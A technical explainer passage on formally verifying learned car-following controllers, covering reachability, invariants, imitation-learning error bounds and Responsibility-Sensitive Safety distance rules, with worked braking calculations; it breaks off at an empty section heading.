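# Formally verifying learned driving controllers: why imitation gives no guarantee against collisions

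## What it means to guarantee that a learned controller never collides

Formally verifying a learned driving controller means trying to prove mathematically that a car using it cannot crash in any situation that a stated model allows. The controller, or policy, is the function that turns the car's observations into actions such as braking, accelerating or steering. Engineers can write this function by hand, but increasingly they fit it to data, often recordings of people driving. Nobody can check a fitted function with a million parameters by reading it.

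The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The state consists of the gap between the cars and the speed of each car. The controller reads these values and commands the follower's acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The gap changes at a rate equal to the lead car's speed minus the follower's. The controller does not determine what the lead car does. In *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019) checked a cruise controller learned from human drivers and let the lead car do anything within fixed limits on speed and acceleration.

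Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary regression on recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*. An optimiser picks the parameters θ of the controller π_θ to minimise the average loss ℓ(π_θ(*o*), *a*) over the recording, where ℓ measures how far the controller's action is from the recorded one. The controller's output does not change the recording.

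On the road, the controller's actions change what it observes next. If it brakes slightly late, the next observation shows a slightly smaller gap. Engineers call the controller and the car, connected in this way, the closed loop. The controller in Kieto (2026), *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, acts twenty times a second, so a one-minute drive consists of 1,200 decisions, and every decision after the first starts from a situation that the earlier ones helped to create. The training loss is computed on recorded driving, so it doesn't measure whether the closed loop leads to a collision.

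### A claim about every start and every lead car

Collision-freedom is a property of the closed loop. It means that the gap stays above zero for every permitted starting state, every permitted behaviour of the lead car, and every moment up to the time horizon. In *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a University of Illinois lecture built around a car braking behind another, Mitra (2026) calls one complete run of the model an execution and considers the model safe only if no execution reaches an unsafe state. A single execution that reaches one is a counterexample and refutes the claim that the model is safe.

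Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, start from the everyday demand that a car should never cause a collision. They replace "cause" with "be in", because causation raises questions of liability that their logic cannot express, and they add a time horizon. A car that begins at 33 m/s (about 119 km/h) and 50 m behind a stopped vehicle will hit it whatever the controller commands, so a true guarantee must exclude that starting state. The property only rules out collisions, so a car that never moves off satisfies it. Mitra classifies requirements like "eventually catch up with the lead car" separately, as liveness, and a proof of collision-freedom has no bearing on them.

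People often offer three other things as if they were this guarantee.

A low crash rate does not guarantee that a controller never collides, because the rate weights each situation by how often it comes up, so a rare one hardly affects it. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, consider disturbances that add to or subtract from the acceleration a car commands. They say it isn't safe to ignore disturbances with a probability of only 5 percent, because one may still occur during a long drive. Unless a probabilistic answer is good enough, the analysis has to include everything that is possible, however unlikely.

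A clean test record doesn't guarantee that a controller never collides. Kieto trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the CARLA simulator's autopilot, which is an algorithm rather than a human driver, and reports that the network drove for hours without a collision. But it was alone on the road, so the record is almost no evidence about car-following, because there was no lead car to hit. Adding traffic and more hours would help, but any set of tests, in simulation or on real roads, covers only a sample of possible situations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily. Their small worked example shows how this happens. The system has four modes of operation, and only 6 of 5,000 random runs ever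 entered one particular mode.

The third is small imitation error. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran VaVAM, a model that plans a path from camera images, in a photorealistic simulator and measured how far its plans lay from the human driver's path. The median distance was 1.2 m in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes that the car completed, so the plans were closer to the human path when the car crashed. This makes closeness a poor stand-in for safety, but it is not evidence that closeness causes crashes, because the study tested one model in one simulator and the two groups of episodes involved different situations. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driving software openpilot, reports a similar result from training. A longer round of offline imitation gave the lowest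 displacement error in its family of variants but also added the most zero scores for at-fault incidents.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods and found that a composite offline score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, while the offline collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45. But even a perfect rank correlation would only put the methods in the right order, which doesn't guarantee that the best one never collides.

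### One braking car, worked through

Suppose the lead car has stopped in the lane and the follower brakes as hard as it can. From speed *v*, at a constant deceleration *a*, it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way down is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of

*v*²/(2*a*).

Lin and colleagues use a top highway speed of 33 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s². At those values, a car travels 33²/(2 × 4), or about 136 m, before it stops, which takes a little more than eight seconds.

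Suppose the permitted starts have a gap of exactly 150 m and any speed from 22 to 33 m/s. The reachable set consists of every combination of gap and speed that the car passes through from any of those starts. The formula gives the gap at the end of each run, which ranges from 89.5 m for the slowest car to about 14 m for the fastest. Because the gap only shrinks during a run, it is never smaller than this final value, so no reachable state is a collision. This short calculation covers infinitely many starts, which no finite number of test runs could do.

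The calculation is harder once a neural network picks the acceleration and the lead car can move as it likes. Verification tools then compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones too. A crude over-approximation for the braking car divides time into one-second steps and treats the car as holding its starting speed through each step. A braking car never exceeds that speed, so the estimate is never shorter than the true stopping distance. For the fastest car it gives 33 + 29 + 25 + ... + 1 = 153 m. That is more than the 150 m available, so the over-approximation contains a collision. With half-second steps, the total for the same car and brakes drops to 144.5 m, which proves the car safe.

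An invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, gives a proof without stepping through time. For the braking car, one such set contains all states in which the gap exceeds the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*). During braking, the gap shrinks at the rate *v*. The braking distance shrinks at the same rate, because its time derivative is *v*/*a* times the rate of change of speed, which is −*a*. The margin therefore stays constant, and a car that starts with a positive margin keeps it until it stops.

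Mitra gives the general method under the name "inductive invariant". The proof must show that every permitted start lies in the set, that one step from anywhere in the set leads back into the set, and that the set contains no collision. It follows by induction that no permitted start leads to a collision. The set need not include every safe state. In Mitra's proof for an emergency-braking car, the invariant bounds the braking time by *v*/*a*, and the proof then multiplies this by the full initial speed, as though the car did not slow down until the end. The result is *v*²/*a*, which for the values above is 272 m, twice the true braking distance. The proof is valid, but it covers fewer starts and excludes a car that begins to brake at 150 m.

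### "Safe" and "not shown safe"

A verifier is sound if the property holds in the model whenever the verifier returns "safe". Soundness follows almost directly from over-approximation, because the enlarged set contains the true reachable set. If there is no collision in the enlarged set, there is none in the true reachable set.

Mitra warns that an overlap between the computed set and the unsafe states does not imply a real counterexample. The one-second steps, for example, produced a collision that the car cannot have. When the verifier cannot prove safety, it must therefore answer "not shown safe". The controller may be dangerous, but it is also possible that the steps were too coarse to prove a safe controller safe, or that the computer ran out of memory.

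Showing that a controller is unsafe requires a concrete run that begins from a permitted start, with a permitted lead car, and ends in a crash. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that tools which propagate over-approximated sets forward through time cannot produce such a run. Other programs search for one by simulating repeatedly, adjusting the start and the disturbances to bring the car closer to an unsafe state. Engineers call this falsification. It can expose a bad controller, but failing to find a crash does not prove the controller safe, because the search is not exhaustive.

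For the general class of models used here, no tool can compute the reachable set exactly and return a definite yes or no every time. These models are hybrid automata, which switch between discrete modes (say, cruising and emergency braking), each with its own equations of motion. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that reachability is undecidable even for automata whose continuous variables are all clocks, except for one stopwatch that can pause. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that can only raise, lower and test two counters but can in principle run any program. An automaton of this kind can simulate such a machine, so that it reaches a chosen state exactly when the machine halts. A procedure that always settled reachability would therefore also settle whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing showed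 in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, switching alone is enough to make reachability undecidable, even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode, and so is nonlinear motion without any switching. Henzinger and colleagues found a decidable class, in which each variable's rate of change stays within fixed bounds and the variable takes a fresh value whenever those bounds change. A car violates the second condition when it brakes, because its speed carries over from cruising into braking. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) showed that limiting the time horizon restores decidability for a broad class of automata with constant bounds on each rate, provided no variable ever decreases, but that the result fails once rates of both signs are allowed, as they must be to model a car's speed.

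Undecidability means that no single procedure can always finish with the right answer, but a particular car may still be verifiable. The proof for the braking example took only a few lines. Verification tools are therefore designed to be sound, even though they sometimes fail to reach an answer.

### A proof about a model

Every proof of this kind is about equations, and it applies to a physical car only as far as the equations describe that car. Fulton and Platzer state that their guarantee for learned controllers holds as long as the differential equations are accurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that once the proof is done, the remaining work is to check during operation that the model is still correct.

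Mitra notes that the simple braking model in the lecture leaves out acceleration and friction, sensing errors, uncertainty about the lead car, and the timing of the control loop. Mitra also considers finding such assumptions a valuable side effect of verification. This seems right, because a test drive can succeed without anyone learning what its success depended on. The braking proof above assumed that the brakes deliver the full 4 m/s², that the measured gap is accurate, that the lead car does not roll backwards, and that braking begins immediately.

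The fastest car in that example had about 14 m to spare, which leaves little room for errors in all four. Fulton and Platzer's version of the formula subtracts the worst disturbance from the braking power before dividing. If a downhill slope reduces braking by 1 m/s², the braking distance at 33 m/s grows from 136 m to about 182 m. A half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 16.5 m. Either one would make the car hit the stopped vehicle 150 m ahead, even with no error in the proof.

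## Why copying human drivers gives no such guarantee

A controller can have a low average error on recorded states and still collide when started from some permitted states. Human recordings also contain the least data on the situations that lead to crashes.

### What the training loss leaves open

If a controller has learned a recording well, a second controller could pick the same action in every recorded state but accelerate at full power everywhere else. Both would have the same training loss, so minimising the loss cannot distinguish them. Real networks vary more smoothly than the second controller and usually do something sensible between recorded states, but nobody has proved that they do so in the states that matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about imitation in general, that success in the closed loop depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states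 the controller meets while running.

Recordings of human driving include few dangerous states because people avoid them. Lin and colleagues found that their cruise controller was not safe when it relied only on what it had learned, which they attribute to training data with no collisions or near-collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, adds that even when difficult situations are recorded, the human's response may be a poor one to copy.

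Averaging makes this worse. Suppose one recorded state in 100,000 is a near-collision in which the driver braked at 4 m/s² and the controller does not brake at all. The squared error there is 16, which adds 0.00016 to the average loss. If the controller is off by 0.1 m/s² in every other state, those errors add 0.01, about sixty times as much. Reducing them by 2 percent would lower the average loss more than matching the driver's braking in the near-collision.

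Human drivers crash, so even a controller that matched a driver in every state would crash wherever that driver would.

### A crash computed from published gains

One of the controllers that Lin and colleagues learned from human driving uses a car-following law proposed by Walter Helly in 1959. It sets the follower's acceleration to

*a* = *C*₁(*v*_l − *v*_f) + *C*₂(*g* − *D*), with *D* = α + β*v*_f,

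where *g* is the gap, *v*_l and *v*_f are the speeds of the lead car and the follower, and *D* is the gap that the follower aims for. The first term slows the follower when it is closing in. The second slows it when the gap is too small and speeds it up when the gap is too large. The constants fitted to the human data are *C*₁ = 0.0425, *C*₂ = 0.0051, α = 22.37 and β = 0.1. At 33 m/s, the target gap is 22.37 + 3.3, or about 26 m, which the car covers in 0.8 seconds.

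The highway settings of Lin and colleagues allow a follower to start at 33 m/s, 150 m behind a car that holds a steady 22 m/s. The first term contributes −0.47 m/s² and the second +0.63 m/s², so the follower speeds up at first. Solving the equations from this start with the published constants gives the run below, which Lin and colleagues do not report.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Follower's speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap needed if braking at 4 m/s² (m) |
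|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 33.0 | +0.17 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 94 | 33.1 | −0.12 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 41 | 31.9 | −0.34 | 12.2 |
| 14.6 | 0 | 30.0 | −0.47 | 8.0 |

The follower hits the lead car after 14.6 seconds, at a closing speed of 8.0 m/s (29 km/h). It never brakes harder than 0.47 m/s². With full brakes, it would have needed only 11²/(2 × 4), or about 15 m, to slow to the lead car's speed. Full braking that began 13 seconds into the run, with about 13 m left, would still have prevented the crash.

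When two cars travel at nearly the same speed, gains of this size produce small, smooth corrections, much as a human driver would. But the control law is linear, so it applies the same low gains at a closing speed of 11 m/s, when a human would see the slow car ahead and brake.

The run above lets the follower slightly exceed 33 m/s. If its speed is capped at that value, as in the settings of Lin and colleagues, it crashes after 14.9 seconds at 7.8 m/s. Lin and colleagues give the law's strongest deceleration as 1.68 m/s², for a follower closing at 33 m/s, but their printed gains yield only about 1.53 m/s² in that case, even at zero gap. Setting β to 1 instead of 0.1 would produce 1.68, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. With β = 1 the follower still crashes, after 16.5 seconds at 5.8 m/s. Under either value the law uses less than half of the available braking, and the formal check described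 in a later section does not clear this controller either.

### Small errors and the length of the drive

The Helly follower started in an unusual state. A controller can also reach one through its own small errors, which move each later observation a little further from anything in the recording.

Lin and colleagues measured this drift. They first had each controller predict one step ahead from the human driver's actual state, then had it drive a whole episode from the human's starting state, with each step building on the controller's previous one. The Helly controller's error rose from 0.0317 on single steps to 0.1124 over whole episodes. A feed-forward neural network's error rose more than eightfold, from 0.0408 to 0.3451. A conventional feedback controller matched the humans less closely than the network on single steps, with an error of 0.0543, but more closely over whole episodes,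 with an error of 0.1387.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad the drift can get. In their result, a drive has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. *J*(π) is the expected total cost when the controller π drives, and *J*(π\*) is the same for the demonstrator π\*. The error ε is the probability that the controller picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states in the demonstrator's drives.

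The bound takes only a few steps to derive if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state:

1. Let the controller and the demonstrator start in the same state and meet the same traffic. They stay in identical states until the controller first picks a different action.
2. The probability that this has happened by any given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities at the individual steps. Over the whole drive, these add up to *T*ε.
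3. After the first different action, the controller may be in a state that no recording covers, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every later step.
4. The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most *T*ε. There are *T* steps, which gives

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

Suppose a controller errs on average once in 10,000 steps of recorded driving. Over a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, as before, that rate would give 0.12 expected errors, but the bound allows for 144 bad steps. For a ten-minute drive, the bound allows for 14,400 bad steps, which is more than the 12,000 steps in the drive, so it no longer rules anything out.

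This is an upper limit, and most controllers will do better, but some tasks come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a 2006 example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. With the same error rate and 1,200 steps, the paper's formula for this example gives about 67 expected mistakes instead of 0.12.

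### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

The bound grows so fast because the controller learns only from the demonstrator's states. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to address this. It begins with ordinary cloning, then lets the learned controller drive and records the states it reaches. The expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state. DAgger adds these pairs to the old data, trains a new controller on all of it, and repeats the cycle. If the controller tends to drift too close to the car ahead, the next round of data contains examples of what to do when too close.

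The improved guarantee applies to a controller whose error is ε on the states that it reaches itself:

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε.

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover well enough to keep *u* at or below 10, the bound for the one-minute drive falls from 144 to 1.2.

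The bound depends on the size of *u*. If a car travelling at 33 m/s is 100 m from a stopped vehicle, no expert can prevent a collision, because the car needs 136 m to stop. Near states like this, one wrong action can lead to a penalty at every remaining step of the drive, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the quadratic bound returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can beat quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert.

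DAgger's proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which training a neural network does not normally provide. Someone also has to label all those states, and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats this manual work as a bottleneck that stops the method from scaling to large driving datasets.

### Accelerations are harder to copy than button presses

The error ε counts any action that differs from the demonstrator's, which suits a game with a few buttons but not continuous acceleration commands. If a controller commands −1.37 m/s² when the driver chose −1.40, that counts as an error, and such differences will occur at nearly every step. The controller's ε is therefore close to 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless.

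*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that imitation with continuous actions differs from imitation with discrete ones. For discrete actions, results since 2010 have been encouraging. The paper cites a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that cloning can avoid any penalty for longer tasks if it trains with the log-loss, which depends on the probability that the controller assigned to the demonstrator's action.

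For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much worse result than the quadratic bound. They construct tasks in which the learned controller's error when it runs exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially.

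The proof pairs two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, but it must still copy the actions it was shown. Any smooth controller that does so will destabilise one of the two systems, where small errors then grow exponentially. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would imitate the experts poorly.

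The result covers smooth controllers that are deterministic or add the same random noise in every state, and more complex controllers can avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around its usual path. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

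One way to keep errors from compounding is action chunking, in which the controller chooses several actions at once and executes them without using new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks keep the error from growing with the length of the task. Car-following is not obviously stable in this sense. If the follower's commands are fixed in advance, a speed error of 0.5 m/s does not fade, and after ten seconds it has changed the gap by 5 m. Longer chunks also delay the follower's reaction to a braking lead car.

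Even with the best possible constants, none of these theorems would prove that a controller never collides, because they all bound an expected value. The expected number of collisions, like the crash rate, can be low even if there is a permitted start from which the controller crashes every time.

### What the driver knew and the controller does not

A controller may also be unable to copy the driver. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the error that remains when no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert "misspecification error", and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. The Helly law, for example, has four constants and takes only the gap and two speeds as input. A human follower also notices brake lights, and often the traffic beyond the lead car. No choice of constants can reproduce the driver's reactions to these,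 because the law does not receive them as input.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the harm caused by such a mismatch. Their demonstrator was an algorithm in the CARLA simulator, not a human, so they could control exactly what information it used. The original version used the simulator's internal data, so it braked for pedestrians not visible to the learner's cameras and judged gaps from exact speeds. They restricted it to road users within the camera's view and made it more cautious near visible hazards, at night and in heavy rain. Then they trained the same network on the same amount of data from each version.

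The learner's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, where errors have more time to add up, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short routes. The demonstrator drove no better than before, so the gain came from demonstrations that the learner could follow.

Extra inputs can also do harm. A car that is accelerating now is nearly always still accelerating a twentieth of a second later. If the controller can read its own acceleration, it can achieve a low training loss by repeating what it is already doing, and may never learn that people brake because of the car in front. Relying on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it is called causal confusion. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier planner, trained to imitate recordings,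 that lost nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop driving when given additional data about its own car's motion. The paper's own controller, which trained by driving in a simulator, did better with such data. This fits the explanation, since a controller that only repeats its current action soon gets into trouble when it has to drive.

### More data, better demonstrators, reinforcement learning

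More data does help. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The training loss fell as a power law as they increased computation, growing the models and data together, and results in closed-loop simulation also improved. This is evidence that offline training affects how a car drives. But a power law never reaches zero with finite computation, so this kind of improvement can't guarantee zero collisions.

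The kind of data also matters. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an earlier study found that adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding scenarios at random. However, someone still has to think of these scenarios or wait for them to happen, and can only collect a finite number.

A very careful driver never gets into a near-collision and so never shows how to get out of one. The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues about spread-out data suggests that somewhat varied driving makes better training material than flawless driving. But mistakes in the recordings are harmful. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies experts whose intended actions are sometimes corrupted by noise, with probability η at each step. A learner can match the noisy recordings closely and still be far from the driver's intended behaviour. The bound on that gap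 contains the factor 1/(1 − η)^(*H*+2), where *H* is the number of steps. With 1 percent noise and a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, this factor is over 170,000. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the gap grows exponentially with the number of steps for every method that learns only from such recordings.

Reinforcement learning is the most serious of the proposed remedies because the controller learns by driving in a simulator, where it reaches the states that its own errors lead to. It tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. An influential 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues combined imitation on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco with a simple reward that penalised the car for coming within a metre of other vehicles or the road edge. Where recordings were plentiful, imitation could guide the controller, and elsewhere the reward did. A failure meant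 a collision or leaving the road within a ten-second segment. On the hardest test scenarios, the combined method had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone, but most of the failures remained.

Canevaro and colleagues (October 2026) trained the same small network in two ways on human recordings from nuPlan, a simulated driving benchmark with scores up to 100. The cloned network scored 32.4 when the surrounding cars reacted to the controlled one. The network trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with a reward for staying near the human's recorded position and speed, scored 86.5. In a simpler highway simulator, the share of episodes that ended early fell from 48.7 percent with cloning to 7.3 percent with reinforcement learning. Since the network was identical, nearly all of the difference must come from the training procedure, which is strong evidence that training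 only on recorded states was the problem.

It is still not a guarantee, given the remaining 7.3 percent. The other vehicles in nuPlan training replayed their recorded movements without reacting, because the human's path is no longer a sensible target once the traffic has changed. More fundamentally, reinforcement learning maximises an average over simulated drives, so a rare collision has little effect on the result, and training may well never sample the drive in which it happens.

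### A missing guarantee is not evidence of danger

A controller trained by imitation can still be collision-free, even though its training does not establish this. Suppose the demonstrator always brakes at 4 m/s² and the learner copies this exactly. The learner is provably collision-free from the starts in the earlier braking example, 150 m behind a stopped vehicle at 22 to 33 m/s. The proof comes from the braking formula, and it would be just as valid if an engineer had written the controller by hand.

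The theorems about compounding error show that imitation fails on some tasks, but nobody has shown that following a car on a motorway is one of them. *Physical AI* argues that when imitation fails, engineers should look for causes such as gaps in the data or a change in conditions between training and deployment, instead of blaming supervised learning itself. It also notes that learning from human demonstrations has succeeded on tasks where the reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with failed.

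The Helly crash likewise shows only that one set of gains is unsafe. A different set, fitted to other drivers, might avoid a collision from the same start, and the training loss would not show which of the two was safe.

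## Stating the property and the assumptions to be proved

Distinguishing a safe set of gains from an unsafe one requires a proof. To write one, someone has to define exactly what counts as a collision, which states the cars can start in, how they move and what the other driver may do, all of which everyday talk about safety leaves open. Whether a controller passes can depend on these choices.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) makes these choices for two cars on a straight single lane. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not by imitation, drives one of them. The model represents each car by its centre point and gives both cars the length *L*, so they collide when their centres are less than *L* apart. Earlier sections measured gaps from bumper to bumper, so those gaps are *L* shorter than the distance between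 centres.

The cars follow the same equations of motion as in the earlier examples, with speeds kept between zero and a fixed limit. When a braking car stops, the model sets its acceleration to zero, because otherwise the car would start moving backward.

The controller chooses a new acceleration at least once every *T* seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals, so the follower can go at most *T* seconds without reacting. The follower can always brake at a rate of at least *b*, and sometimes harder. The model does not assume that the lead car drives sensibly. The lead car can change its acceleration at any moment and brake at any rate up to a maximum *B*, which is at least as large as *b*.

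### Comparing where the two cars stop

Suppose both cars start to brake now, the lead car at *B* and the follower at *b*. From speeds *v*_l and *v*_f, they travel *v*_l²/(2*B*) and *v*_f²/(2*b*) before they stop. They come to rest without touching if the gap *g* between their centres satisfies

*g* > *v*_f²/(2*b*) − *v*_l²/(2*B*) + *L*.

Comparing only the final positions is enough to rule out an earlier collision, because the lead car brakes at least as hard as the follower. Once the follower is the faster car, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap only shrinks from then on. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest. A lead car that brakes more gently than *B* is always further along the road than one that brakes at *B*, so the worst case, braking at *B*, covers all the others.

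If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with *b* = 5 m/s², *B* = 8 m/s², *T* = 1 s and *L* = 5 m, the follower needs 90 m to stop and the lead car needs 56.25 m. The gap must therefore exceed 90 − 56.25 + 5 = 38.75 m.

That is enough only if the follower brakes now. If the controller picks some other acceleration *a*, the car may keep it for *T* seconds before the next decision. In that time it covers *v*_f*T* + *aT*²/2, and it then has to brake from the new speed *v*_f + *aT*. Adding the two distances and simplifying shows that the required gap grows by

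(1 + *a*/*b*)(*v*_f*T* + *aT*²/2).

The second bracket is the distance travelled before the next decision. The first is a multiplier, which accounts for the change in speed:

- If the follower coasts (*a* = 0), the multiplier is 1. The car covers 30 m, and the gap must exceed 68.75 m.
- If it accelerates at 5 m/s², the multiplier is 2. The car covers 32.5 m, which adds 65 m, and the gap must exceed 103.75 m.
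- If it brakes at half the guaranteed rate, the multiplier is ½. The car covers 28.75 m, and the gap must exceed about 53.1 m.

If the chosen braking would stop the car within *T* seconds, Prebet and colleagues use its stopping position directly, because the car will not move again before the next decision. A later section explains the machine-checked proof that uses these conditions.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

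The last of the three main figures, 103.75 m, matches an earlier rule from the Intel company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, named their approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its rule for two cars travelling in the same direction sets the minimum distance to

*v*_r ρ + ½*a*_max ρ² + (*v*_r + ρ*a*_max)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

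or to zero if this is negative. Here *v*_r is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f that of the front car, so the subscript f has changed its meaning. The response time is ρ, *a*_max is the rear car's strongest acceleration, *b*_min the braking it must achieve, and *b*_max the strongest braking it expects from the front car. The values above give 30 + 2.5 + 122.5 − 56.25 = 98.75 m. RSS measures from bumper to bumper, and adding one car length gives 103.75 m.

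Under RSS, a gap shorter than the formula's distance is dangerous whatever the rear car is doing, and that car then has ρ seconds to start braking. Prebet and colleagues instead use the formula to check each action before the rear car takes it. At a gap of 80 m, their condition still lets the rear car coast but not accelerate.

The name includes the word "responsibility" because no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot avoid one if the cars around it all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot. They therefore promise instead that it will never cause a crash. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) takes the same view, and describes other work that predicts where nearby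 cars could go, excluding any behaviour for which only their drivers would be to blame.

RSS bases its definition of "cause" on the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose actions could harm others. When a situation becomes dangerous, the rear car must start braking at *b*_min or harder within ρ seconds, and the front car must not brake harder than *b*_max. If they crash, the car that broke its obligation is to blame. If all drivers comply, there are no crashes. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later confirmed this for the longitudinal rules with a theorem prover in *Slow Down, Move Over*.

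The theorem is still about collisions, but blame enters through its assumptions. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that each car may assume that the others meet their obligations and must meet its own. Other assumptions have nothing to do with anyone's conduct. In Hasuo's example, the proof assumes that no comet hits the front car and stops it instantly.

Dividing up the duties also prevents them from conflicting. Prebet and colleagues analyse the case in which the car behind may accelerate freely and the controlled car, in front, can avoid being hit only by speeding up. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s under a speed limit of 40 m/s, and the rear car can accelerate at 5 m/s² while the front car is guaranteed only 3 m/s², their centres must be more than about 11.7 m apart. But a car with traffic both ahead and behind might then have to brake and accelerate at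 once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite this conflict as a reason not to require the front car to speed up. When only the rear car has a duty, a driver can work out the limit set by each neighbour separately and obey the strictest.

RSS requires a driver to make an evasive manoeuvre, even when another car is at fault, if doing so would prevent a crash without causing a second one. In an example from Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must swerve into the next lane even if that breaks a rule about lane markings.

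*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that the original proposal states its rules without a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper recasts the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions.

### Which starts to allow, and for how long

Prebet and colleagues require the brake-now condition to hold at the start, which here means a gap above 38.75 m. No controller that starts closer can prevent a collision if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes at only 5 m/s², so the proof must exclude these starts, like the earlier one 50 m behind a stopped vehicle. Another assumption is that the controller makes a decision right at the start. If it had made one just before, the follower could coast for a second before braking, and 38.75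 m would be too little.

A car that begins from an excluded start may still avoid a collision, since most lead cars do not make an emergency stop at the worst possible moment, so it must still behave sensibly. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 German law that requires automated cars to have a system designed to avoid and reduce damage. They conclude that the car must distinguish avoidable from unavoidable collisions early, so that it prepares for an impact immediately, but only when it can't avoid one.

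The proof also needs a time horizon, and a short one can miss a collision that braking can no longer prevent. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s has 125 m of clear road before a stopped vehicle, and the verifier looks two seconds ahead. Holding that speed passes the check, because the car covers only 60 m in that time. But it then has 65 m left and needs 90 m to stop.

The stopping-position condition avoids this because it covers the motion until both cars have stopped. It also carries over from one decision to the next. If the follower starts just over 103.75 m behind and accelerates for a second while the lead car brakes at full strength, the follower is then doing 35 m/s and the lead car 22 m/s, with their centres just over 97.25 m apart. At these speeds, the brake-now condition requires more than 35²/10 − 22²/16 + 5 = 97.25 m, so the follower can still stop in time. The next decision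 therefore starts from a permitted state, and by induction so does every later one, so the guarantee holds for a trip of any length.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* describes RSS and similar methods as guaranteeing that a car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. This understates the RSS guarantee, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend to unlimited time by induction. A similar induction can extend a fixed-time proof indefinitely, provided the proof shows that every run ends in a permitted starting state.

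### Changing one assumption at a time

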